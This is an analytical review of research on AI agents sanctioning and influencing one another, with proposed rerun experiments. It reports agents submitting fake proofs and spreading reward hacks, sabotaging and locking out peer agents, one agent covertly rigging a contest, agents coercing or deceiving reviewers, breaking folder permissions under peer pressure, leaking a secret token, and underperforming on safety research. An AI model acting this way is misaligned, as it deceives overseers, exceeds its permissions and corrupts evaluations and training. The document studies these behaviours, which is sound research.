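Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five more cheated after holding back. Another 24 refused and objected in some way, and 62 never noticed. Of the 38 agents known to have noticed, 63% objected. That share may be too high, because none of the four groups covers agents that noticed, stayed honest and said nothing. The objectors also shared a model and could read each other's warnings, so their objections were not independent.

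Agents objected to the cheating in several ways. Prover-beta warned three others privately, filed reports demanding disqualifications and stopped working on proofs. Prover-rho checked that the flaw was real, posted a public warning, reported it and left the simulation. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. These objections had no effect on the cheats, because the agents had no means of penalising them and nobody was reading the complaints. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the agents understood the complaint channel as a line to the organisers, so the demands for disqualification were attempted sanctions.

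One reason to read this as norm enforcement is that every agent's prompt explicitly stated the rule. The prompts did not ask agents to police each other, so obedience is a weaker explanation here than in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. But the agents had a tool for reporting "bugs or grievances", and some may have used it simply because it was there.

The objectors also had something to gain. The software permanently closed each problem once it accepted a proof, so every fake took a problem away from agents still working on it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that prover-beta discovered the fakes after losing a difficult problem. Prover-phi demanded that the problems be reopened, which would have given honest agents another chance at them. An accusation can be both accurate and selfish, as in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing environment.

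Losing the problem may explain only why prover-beta noticed the fake proof, not why it objected, since a beaten agent has good reason to read the winning proof. Even an agent that would object to any fake proof would be more likely to find one for a problem it had lost. The coder therefore needs to know whether agents objected equally to fake proofs of problems they had never tried.

The best evidence against pure self-interest is that the objectors could have cheated too. Prover-rho had confirmed that the method worked, and an agent that only wanted to collect solved problems would have done better to use it too, but only if it expected to keep the credit. An agent that believed the threat in its prompt had a selfish reason to stay honest and to get its competitors disqualified.

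Prover-rho's walkout is weak evidence that it cared about more than its own score. It wrote in its public post that all the problems had already been solved by cheating, so it gave up nothing by leaving. Prover-beta's boycott is much better evidence if it stopped while problems were still available.

Some of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw and proposed fixes. If they disclosed their own fake proofs, they were applying the rule to themselves, but if not, they may have been trying to stop others from using a method that had already benefited them.

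The ban may also no longer have been a norm by the end. Bicchieri's definition requires agents to expect that others will comply, and those that saw fakes accepted without consequence had reason to stop expecting this. One concluded that the threat was a bluff. The five that changed sides look like conditional followers, although competitive pressure explains their behavior equally well. Agents that kept objecting may have believed, correctly, that most of the swarm was still honest. They may also have been committed to genuine proofs regardless of what others did, which would count as a preference.

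Prover-phi guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test for cheating, so a wish to impress them is a serious alternative explanation for its behaviour. Prover-beta's private messages to other agents are harder to explain this way, unless it assumed that the researchers could read those too.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a fluke. But if every run had the same ban and closed solved problems in the same way, repetition can't show which explanation is right. The episode does show that some agents will object to a breach, and look for someone who can punish it, without being told to.

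### Warnings and complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents, unlike the swarm's, belong to thousands of different people. Most run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. About every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked how agents respond when others post instructions that might be risky to follow. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one item from a list of words and phrases such as "use", "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. Software then sorted the comments by keyword into four classes:

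- endorsement, such as "good idea" or "this works";
- norm enforcement, such as "unsafe", "risky", "don't do this" or "against rules";
- toxicity, meaning insults and hostility;
- other, which covered most comments.

Agents enforced norms in a larger share of their comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and expressed endorsement in a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang conclude that agents selectively regulate risky content without human oversight.

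Their method alone can't support that conclusion. The word list detects instructions of any kind, harmless or not. Since "do" is on it, even "What do you think?" would qualify. Longer posts are also more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 200 is on the list, a 34-word post has a 16% chance of qualifying and a 147-word post has a 52% chance. Post length could therefore explain part of the difference in replies.

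Keyword matching can also misclassify a reply. If a post advises agents never to run unknown code and another agent answers "Agreed, that's unsafe", the reply supports the post but contains a word from the norm-enforcement list. Even a genuine warning may have nothing to do with a norm. An agent that points out that a command will delete files is giving useful advice, and the poster loses nothing by receiving it. Human coders who don't know which kind of post a reply belongs to could separate objections to rule-breaking from warnings about practical harm.

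In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) instead argue that what looks like social behaviour on Moltbook is mostly agents following the platform's instruction files, and that agents comment because a checklist in those files includes it. They collected 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and archived copies of the files, and compared activity before and after six changes to them. Daily posts fell by 48% after a redesigned checklist included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed. The files had long advised agents to upvote helpful posts and correct wrong ones, but the researchers found that agents ignored such advice until it became a step in the checklist.

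The evidence is stronger for posting than for judging other agents. After upvoting became an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. That change altered several instructions at once, and the data cover only four days after it.

If agents ignored the advice to correct wrong posts, that advice can't have produced the warnings Manik and Wang found. More plausibly, the checklist got the agents to comment, and the models' training made them cautious about unsafe commands. In that case the warnings reflect a preference, and the same agents would give them on a platform with no rule about safety. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not recode the replies in the earlier study, so they offer a rival explanation of those replies but don't refute the earlier one.

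The Moltbook study reports no evidence that agents enforce community norms. Agents almost never used downvotes, the simplest sanction Moltbook offers. They gave posts 3.16 million upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes, and the 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total.

Agents did complain, however. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reactions to a flood of automated posts that created tokens for trading. Such posts made up 96% of all new posts on 9 February 2026. In communities unrelated to trading, agents wrote 886 posts about the flood, and a language model classified 305 of them as complaints. That is few for a platform with a million posts, which may be why a study of overall patterns found no enforcement.

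Feng and colleagues also compared communities that the token posts had reached with communities they had not, which resembles comparing second-party with third-party punishment. Among communities that discussed the flood, 21 of the 30 affected (70%) and 30 of the 60 unaffected (50%) produced at least one complaint, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 41).

Many of the agents that complained from unaffected communities were probably victims rather than third parties, because agents also read a feed that draws on the whole platform. One complained that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of machine-readable text. This weakens Feng and colleagues' interpretation that the complaints show agents enforcing norms across community boundaries.

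A rule change on Moltbook could help distinguish norm enforcement from personal preference. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the platform's instruction files first prohibited cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, "general", on 14 February. If agents complain to enforce the written rule, complaints per token post should rise in that community after the change but not in others. If they complain because they dislike the clutter, the rate should stay about the same everywhere. Both datasets cover the weeks before and after the change, so this test would not need a new experiment. However, token posts also became rarer after the ban, and agents may already have shared an unwritten norm against spam.

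### Sabotage without a shared rule

Agents can also act in ways that look like punishment when no shared rule is at stake. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

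The agents soon found their work overwritten and assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other by shutting down each other's programs, locking each other out of the machine and disguising their own software as somebody else's. Someone who saw only the lockouts in a log would think that one agent was excluding another for damaging shared work. But the prompts show that each agent was defending its own task, and no instruction about the language applied to all three.

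The agents' own gain explains the lockouts well, because a locked-out agent can't overwrite anything. Retaliation also fits, given what the agents believed about each other. The only apparent norm is a general one against sabotaging colleagues, which the models presumably learned in training, and it would have forbidden the lockouts. One Opus 4.8 agent later wrote that it had "behaved badly".

Models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came after one agent had locked out the others, so coding only the final state would miss many sanctions.

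In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest and keep the winning language. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. The losers accepted the result and gave up their users' original tasks. If one of them had refused, the Rust agent could have locked it out for breaking a rule that all three had accepted, which would have both enforced the rule and advanced the Rust agent's own task. Anyone classifying such a sanction therefore needs to know who wrote the rule.

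### A vote to remove an agent

Emergence, a startup that sells AI software to businesses, runs simulated towns in which agents can vote to delete one another. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), the company reports that agents in its second simulation accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Voters who sincerely believed an unfounded accusation may still have been trying to enforce a rule, so the coder has to establish what they had been told as well as what the target had done.

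A vote to remove an agent may also be weak evidence of any view about that agent, because agents sometimes approve nearly everything. In the first simulation, Akkil and colleagues gave all agents rules against theft, violence and deception, and a proposal needed 70% support to pass. In the town where all ten agents ran on Claude, 98% of votes were in favour.

### Rerun the episode with one thing changed

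Researchers can use logs to establish that a kind of sanction occurs, and sometimes to rule out an explanation for it. Logs can't show how common the behaviour is, because researchers are more likely to write up a revolt against cheating than agents doing mathematics without incident. They also can't show what the same agent would have done under another rule.

With AI agents, it is often possible to find out. If the researchers kept an agent's prompt, memory files and messages, they can restore it to the moment before it opened the first fake proof, change one thing and let it continue. For the DeepMind swarm, they should vary whether the prompt bans the trick or accepts any proof that passes the checker, and whether a solved problem closes for everyone or stays open for others to earn credit. The explanations then make different predictions:

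| Motive | Banned, problems close | Banned, problems stay open | Allowed, problems close | Allowed, problems stay open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding the rule | Objects | Objects | Doesn't object | Doesn't object |
| Dislike of fake proofs | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Wanting the problems | Objects or cheats | Has no reason to object | Uses the trick | Has no reason to object |

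The researchers would have to edit the agent's notes as well as its prompt, since a memory file that still mentions the ban would undo the change. They should also rerun more than the 24 objectors, who are by definition the agents most likely to object. The 62 agents that noticed nothing are more useful, because the researchers could show each one a fake proof, either of a problem it had been working on or of one it had never tried, and measure how much a personal loss affects whether an agent objects. Because the researchers would assign the proofs, noticing one would no longer depend on having lost.

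The other episodes need different changes:

| Episode | What to change | Result that would point to a rule | Result that would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on Moltbook | On a private copy of the site, post the same instructions in communities that forbid them and communities that allow them | Warnings follow the ban | Warnings are equally common in both |
| Anthropic's conflicting agents | Add a shared rule, such as testing code before installing it, and have a scripted agent break it, with compatible tasks in half of the runs | Agents sanction the breach even when tasks are compatible | Agents lock others out only when tasks conflict |
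| Emergence's vote | Restore the town before the vote and make the alleged act legal | Support for removal falls | Support stays the same |

In the Anthropic case, agents might punish others for untested code because it could break their own work. An arbitrary rule, such as a file-naming rule, would remove that motive.

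## Measure what sanctions teach the other agents

Rerunning an episode can show why one agent sanctioned another, but not what the sanctioned agent learned. That also matters to a platform's owner, because what the agent learned can persist after the enforcer leaves. Suppose the shared calendar requires day-first dates, and an enforcer that prefers month-first dates fines agents for following the rule. Once the enforcer is gone, those agents might return to day-first dates, or they might keep using month-first dates in all their work.

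The enforcer's motive doesn't determine which of these happens. Misaligned agents in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing environment mostly reported overfishing, and a target that stayed in the game and understood why it was reported would have fished less, as the rule required. An enforcer that cares only about the rule can also teach something else by accident, for example if its targets never learn why they were fined.

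### Test targets before and after, with the enforcer absent

Before the target meets the enforcer, the experimenter has a separate copy of it complete each of three tasks:

1. enter an event in the shared calendar, which requires day-first dates;
2. write a date in a document that has no rule about dates;
3. enter an event in a different calendar, which requires month-first dates.

The target then works alongside the enforcer for a while. After the enforcer leaves, the experimenter tells the target that nobody can fine it any more, and new copies repeat the three tasks.

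If the enforcer likes month-first dates and the target used both formats about equally at first, the results should differ according to what the target learned:

| What the target learned | Calendar requiring day-first | Document with no rule | Calendar requiring month-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow a calendar's rules | More day-first | No change | More month-first |
| To write what the enforcer likes | More month-first | More month-first | More month-first |
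| A habit of writing day-first dates | More day-first | More day-first | More day-first |
| Only to avoid fines | No change | No change | No change |

The experimenter should choose rules that targets follow only some of the time, because a target that already follows both calendars' rules every time has nothing to learn.

Some targets will change for reasons unrelated to the fines, so the experiment also needs comparison groups. These invented numbers show how often targets write month-first dates where no rule applies:

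| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that the enforcer fined | 40% | 70% |
| Targets that only read its comments | 40% | 60% |
| Targets that never met it | 40% | 45% |

The fined targets moved 30 percentage points toward the enforcer's preference. Of that shift, 5 points would have happened anyway and 15 came from reading the enforcer's comments, leaving 10 attributable to the fines. Another group should receive the same number of fines at random, because targets might respond to any fine by switching formats.

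The first measurement is necessary because the target may not express the preference that the experimenter wrote into its prompt. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas with values taken from real survey respondents. The personas held about 4,000 discussions on topics such as water limits for farmers, with instructions to consider whether they wanted the other side to move toward their own values. Only 2% to 7% of personas drifted over repeated discussions, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. A researcher who compared only the assigned and final views might have blamed the discussions for the large mismatch.

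Experimenters also have to decide where to look for what an agent has learned, because a language-model agent can carry it in its current conversation, in its notes, or in its parameters if a developer trains it further. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) compared the first two. Coding agents received problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass, and they could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Some saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" and then started a new problem with an empty record. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

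Those agents therefore lost most of what they had learned when the conversation ended. A test of sanctions should measure agents both within the conversation and after a fresh start, because a lesson that lasts only within a conversation is much less of a risk on a platform that restarts its agents every day.

### Shaping another agent through its learning

An enforcer may fine another agent because it expects that agent to learn from the fine. Machine-learning researchers call this influence opponent shaping, even when the agents aren't opponents. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with the method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

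Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two agents behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be the reward each can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own,

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the size of the step. It then raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the slope that it follows has a second term:

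∂V₁/∂θ₁ + (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁).

The second term comes from differentiating through the other agent's learning step. It measures how a small change in the first agent's behaviour would alter what the other agent learns, and how much the first agent would gain from that.

A simplified version of the calendar shows why this matters for fines. A target uses day-first dates a share *x* of the time, gains *b* points from each and pays a fine of *f*, so V₂ = (*b* − *f*)*x* and its learning step is η(*b* − *f*). The enforcer spends *k* points for every point it takes away, and each day-first date in the next round is as bad for it as losing *d* points. Its reward is

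V₁ = −*kfx* − *d*[*x* + η(*b* − *f*)].

An ordinary learner treats the target's future behaviour as fixed and counts only what it loses by fining. The slope with respect to *f* is −*kx*, so the learner lowers the fine to zero. For an agent that accounts for the target's learning step, the slope is −*kx* + η*d*. With *x* = 0.5, *k* = 1/3, η = 0.1 and *d* = 10, the slope is about 0.83, so the agent raises the fine.

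The formula also suggests a test of motive. If the target can't learn, η is zero and the enforcer gains nothing from the fine. An experimenter can tell the enforcer that the target keeps no memory and that nobody will train the target on the logs. As with the hidden punishments that Crockett and colleagues used, an enforcer that then stops fining was trying to change the target's later behaviour. Stopping doesn't show that it was pursuing a preference, though, because *d* could reflect either how much it dislikes day-first dates or how much it wants agents to obey a rule against them.

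LOLA's first success was in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners learn to defect every time. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But LOLA requires information about how the other agent learns, and it predicts only one learning step ahead.

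A 2022 method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, removed both limits by treating each complete game as a single move in a longer game. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, agents trained this way learned to extort. They always defected after the other player defected, but cooperated only most of the time after the other player cooperated. The other player still did best by always cooperating, but earned less than the extorting agent. When the researchers instead rewarded the agents for the average score of both players, the agents taught their partners to cooperate fully.

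Someone who saw only how the extortionist treated defectors could easily mistake it for an enforcer of a norm of cooperation. Its defections against players that have done nothing wrong show the difference, because a norm of cooperation would apply to the extortionist too.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents in each pair ran on Gemma 2 2B, a small model. One agent, the learner, adjusted its parameters after every 20-round game to raise its score in that game. The other, the shaper, played five games in a row against the same learner while reading a running tally of past outcomes, and adjusted its parameters only after the fifth, to raise its total over all five. It could therefore benefit from early moves that changed how the learner played later.

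These are the average points per round after training:

| Game | Two learners | Shaper | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (going straight pays if the other swerves) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt (hunting stag pays most, but only if both do) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
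| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner kept cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected, although defecting would have earned the learner at least 1 point per round. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply early in training, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally let it decline further. In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Without a shaper, 90% of pairs hunted the less valuable hare, and with one they consistently hunted stag. Whether shaping exploits the other agent or helps it depends on the payoffs and the shaper's objective.

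These games contain no rule and no separate option to fine anyone. The researchers also trained the shapers to shape, so the results don't show that an ordinary language model would do this unprompted. The main evaluation paired each learner with the shaper it had trained with. A few games against a stranger would have revealed whether the exploited learners had come to cooperate with everyone or only with that partner.

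### Agents built to sanction as their group does

The shapers in those games pursued their own reward. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that instead had a motive to sanction whatever their group sanctioned. The agents, which were not language models, could freeze one another with a beam, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from the target. All agents could see a record of who had hit whom and in what situation. From this record, each agent learned to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent was doing. It received a bonus for hitting an agent when it predicted disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for hitting one when it did not.

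In one of the two environments, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Groups with the built-in motive were more likely to converge on one colour and earned more, even after subtracting what they lost to the beam.

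Some of these groups converged on planting blue, a colour that none of their members preferred, so a shared taste can't explain the pattern. This is unusually clear evidence that sanctions can hold a group to a rule its members don't favour. But the agents earned a reward for punishing correctly, as in the experiment by Köster and colleagues.

The agents' rules came from whatever patterns of hitting arose by chance early in training, which the agents then amplified. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that one early pattern may have been to hit anyone competing for a nearby berry. An agent that copies its group's sanctions could therefore turn other agents' selfish behaviour into a norm.

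In the berry environment, agents with the built-in motive hit one another about as often as agents without it but differed in whom they hit, so counting sanctions would not have revealed the difference. Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely an agent was to be hit after planting the dominant colour with how likely it was after planting another colour or none. They call the difference, on a logarithmic scale, a teaching signal, because a target that wants to avoid hits can learn from it.

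An experimenter can calculate the same signal from a log of fines before testing any target. In the first worked example for the crossed design, the enforcers mainly followed the rule but punished allowed acts they disliked three times as often as other allowed acts. Their targets could learn to follow the rule where one exists and the enforcers' preferences everywhere else.

Agents also learned from sanctions against others. When they could learn only from hits they had personally observed, they still did better than agents without the built-in motive, but not as well as with the public record. The before-and-after test should therefore cover both bystanders and targets. Testing them again later would also help, because a lesson can fade once the offence stops. The researchers had to stop updating the agents' predictions partway through training. Otherwise the group's earnings rose and then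 fell, possibly because agents forgot how to treat an offence that no longer occurred.

### Influence without penalties

Agents can change one another's behaviour just by talking, so a target may move toward the enforcer's preference without any fines. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how much agents' stated values shift when they read other agents' answers. They used ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values, such as self-discipline, and scored the answers from 0 to 10. A target read answers from five other agents, some of which the researchers had prompted to endorse or reject the value strongly. If *x* is the average score of what the target reads and *y* is its own score, then roughly

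*y* = β*x* + *c*.

A β of 0.6 means that raising the other agents' average by one point raises the target's score by 0.6. Averaged over all 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen3-8B, β was low for values such as true friendship and high for values such as preserving one's public image.

The size of β matters most when agents pass opinions along a chain. If each layer of agents passed on exactly a share β of a change, 92% of the change would remain after four layers for a β of 0.98, but less than 1% for a β of 0.28. In simulations with several layers, changes in high-β values likewise persisted, while changes in low-β values died out quickly. An agent at the centre of a network also had more influence than one at the edge. An enforcer that reviews everyone's work could be at the centre, and its remarks might spread its preferences further than its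 fines do. However, these scores describe what agents write about values, not how they act.

Threats are closer to sanctions than opinions are. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent ask a reviewer agent to approve something the reviewer's policy gave it grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Approvals rose by an average of 31 percentage points when the requesting agent was told to deceive the reviewer, 19 when it was told to persuade it, and 6 when it was told to coerce it. Some of the increase came from having more chances, because agents with these instructions could continue after a rejection and agents in the comparison runs could not.

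The agents instructed to coerce had tools that could penalize the reviewer or put a named person at risk. Their threats seem to have achieved little by themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats in these reviews, won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which made them in 98% of its runs. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually said it had not affected their decision. When they approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as a reason. The accompanying arguments may have persuaded them or, as Smith and colleagues also suggest, given them a way to give in without appearing to.

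Pressure had more effect between equals. When two agents negotiated a meeting time, an agent got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs without instructions to coerce and 53.5% with them, although 44.7% of the negotiations ended without a meeting. The reviews and negotiations measured single decisions, so we don't know whether an agent that gave in would have treated the next request differently. To find out, an experimenter could send the same reviewer a similar request from an agent that makes no threats.

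Asking a target why it changed its behavior may not reveal the cause. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test at the security company Check Point in which a finance agent needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open, and read updates from ten scripted teammates. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate had changed its mind about the rule and in 98% when eight had, but in more than 400 violations it never cited a teammate as a reason. Teammates who argued for breaking the rule made violations less common, so other agents may learn more from what an enforcer does than from what it argues.

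### Rejections, warnings and withheld help

Vaid's experiments, which used 20,111 agents on six models, show that penalising one agent can teach others how to cheat. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's accepted cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the record showed nearly all of them as rejected. But the record also showed agents how to cheat, and 59 of 172 (34%) did so after seeing a cheat.

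Correcting the record afterwards, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Platform operators who want penalties to teach the rule should probably hide the details of the offence. Doing so would also have slowed the spread of fake proofs in the DeepMind swarm.

Warnings worked better. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 after a second warning. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round, and 64 planted honest agents either kept quiet or warned the others. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating in the networks without warnings and 12% in those with warnings.

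A warning had much less effect once the platform had approved the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted in the record. Bicchieri's account would predict this if agents took the label as evidence that the group no longer expected them to obey. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that agents do whatever gets their work accepted.

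The warnings named both the rule and the faulty test, so the agents may have responded to either. In the model that Vaid used for the warning experiments, a separate note saying that the test was faulty lowered copying of an accepted cheat from 95% to 81%, which suggests that information about the test accounts for some of the effect. The network results also don't show whether the warnings taught the agents anything lasting, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, leaving no difference for earlier warnings to explain. An experimenter could test for a lasting effect by comparing warned and unwarned agents on a new problem where unwarned agents often cheat.

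Withholding help can lead an agent to follow a rule or to break one. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, groups withheld their reasoning from a newcomer until it followed their norm. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service without revealing a secret token. A forum of other agents had the solution but required the token and a setup script first. Agents leaked the token in 15% of trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. The forum's members might count handing over the token as following a rule, but it breaches the owner's instructions. The three tasks in the before-and-after test should therefore cover the rules of every group that the target works for.

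### Sanctions that affect training

The lessons considered so far mostly last as long as a conversation or a set of notes, but they could last much longer if agents sanction one another during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards. If several agents work together, one agent's success can depend on help from another.

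*Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) proposes that agents could influence training by helping attempts that show behaviour they like and hindering those that show behaviour they dislike. Training would then reinforce the behaviour they like. Suppose half of all attempts are cautious and half are bold, and both kinds normally succeed half the time. Another agent's help raises the success rate of cautious attempts to 60%, and its obstruction lowers that of bold ones to 40%. If each round of training changes the share of each kind in proportion to its success rate, cautious attempts grow from 50% of the total to 60% after one round and 88% after five.

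Khoriaty and Riché point out that the agent doing this might lose hardly any reward, so training would do little to discourage it. That depends on how developers set the rewards, since an agent that shares in its team's success would lose reward by obstructing a teammate. Khoriaty and Riché call their idea conceptual and speculative. ShapeLLM shows that one language model can steer another's training, but only after researchers trained it to do so. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did not write better when the prize was an outcome they preferred, which is some evidence against the assumption that models adjust their effort to suit their preferences.

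*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that one of the company's models did worse on some safety research, and that this was associated with ethical doubts. This suggests that a model's objections can affect the quality of its work, though the association doesn't establish that the doubts caused the drop. The model was doing its own task badly, not responding to another agent's behaviour or making another agent worse off. The finding also doesn't show that the model changed what training reinforced.

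An experimenter could test for social sanction gaming with date formats, where successful gaming would do no harm. A small model would learn to solve problems with help from a second model, whose parameters stay fixed. The experimenter would already have measured which date format the helper prefers, and the format would not affect whether a solution is correct. In half of the training runs the helper would see the learner's dates, and in the other half software would remove them before the helper saw the learner's work. The learner would then complete the three tasks alone. If it has moved toward the helper's preferred format only in the runs where the helper could see the dates, the helper's choices about when to help have shaped what training reinforced.
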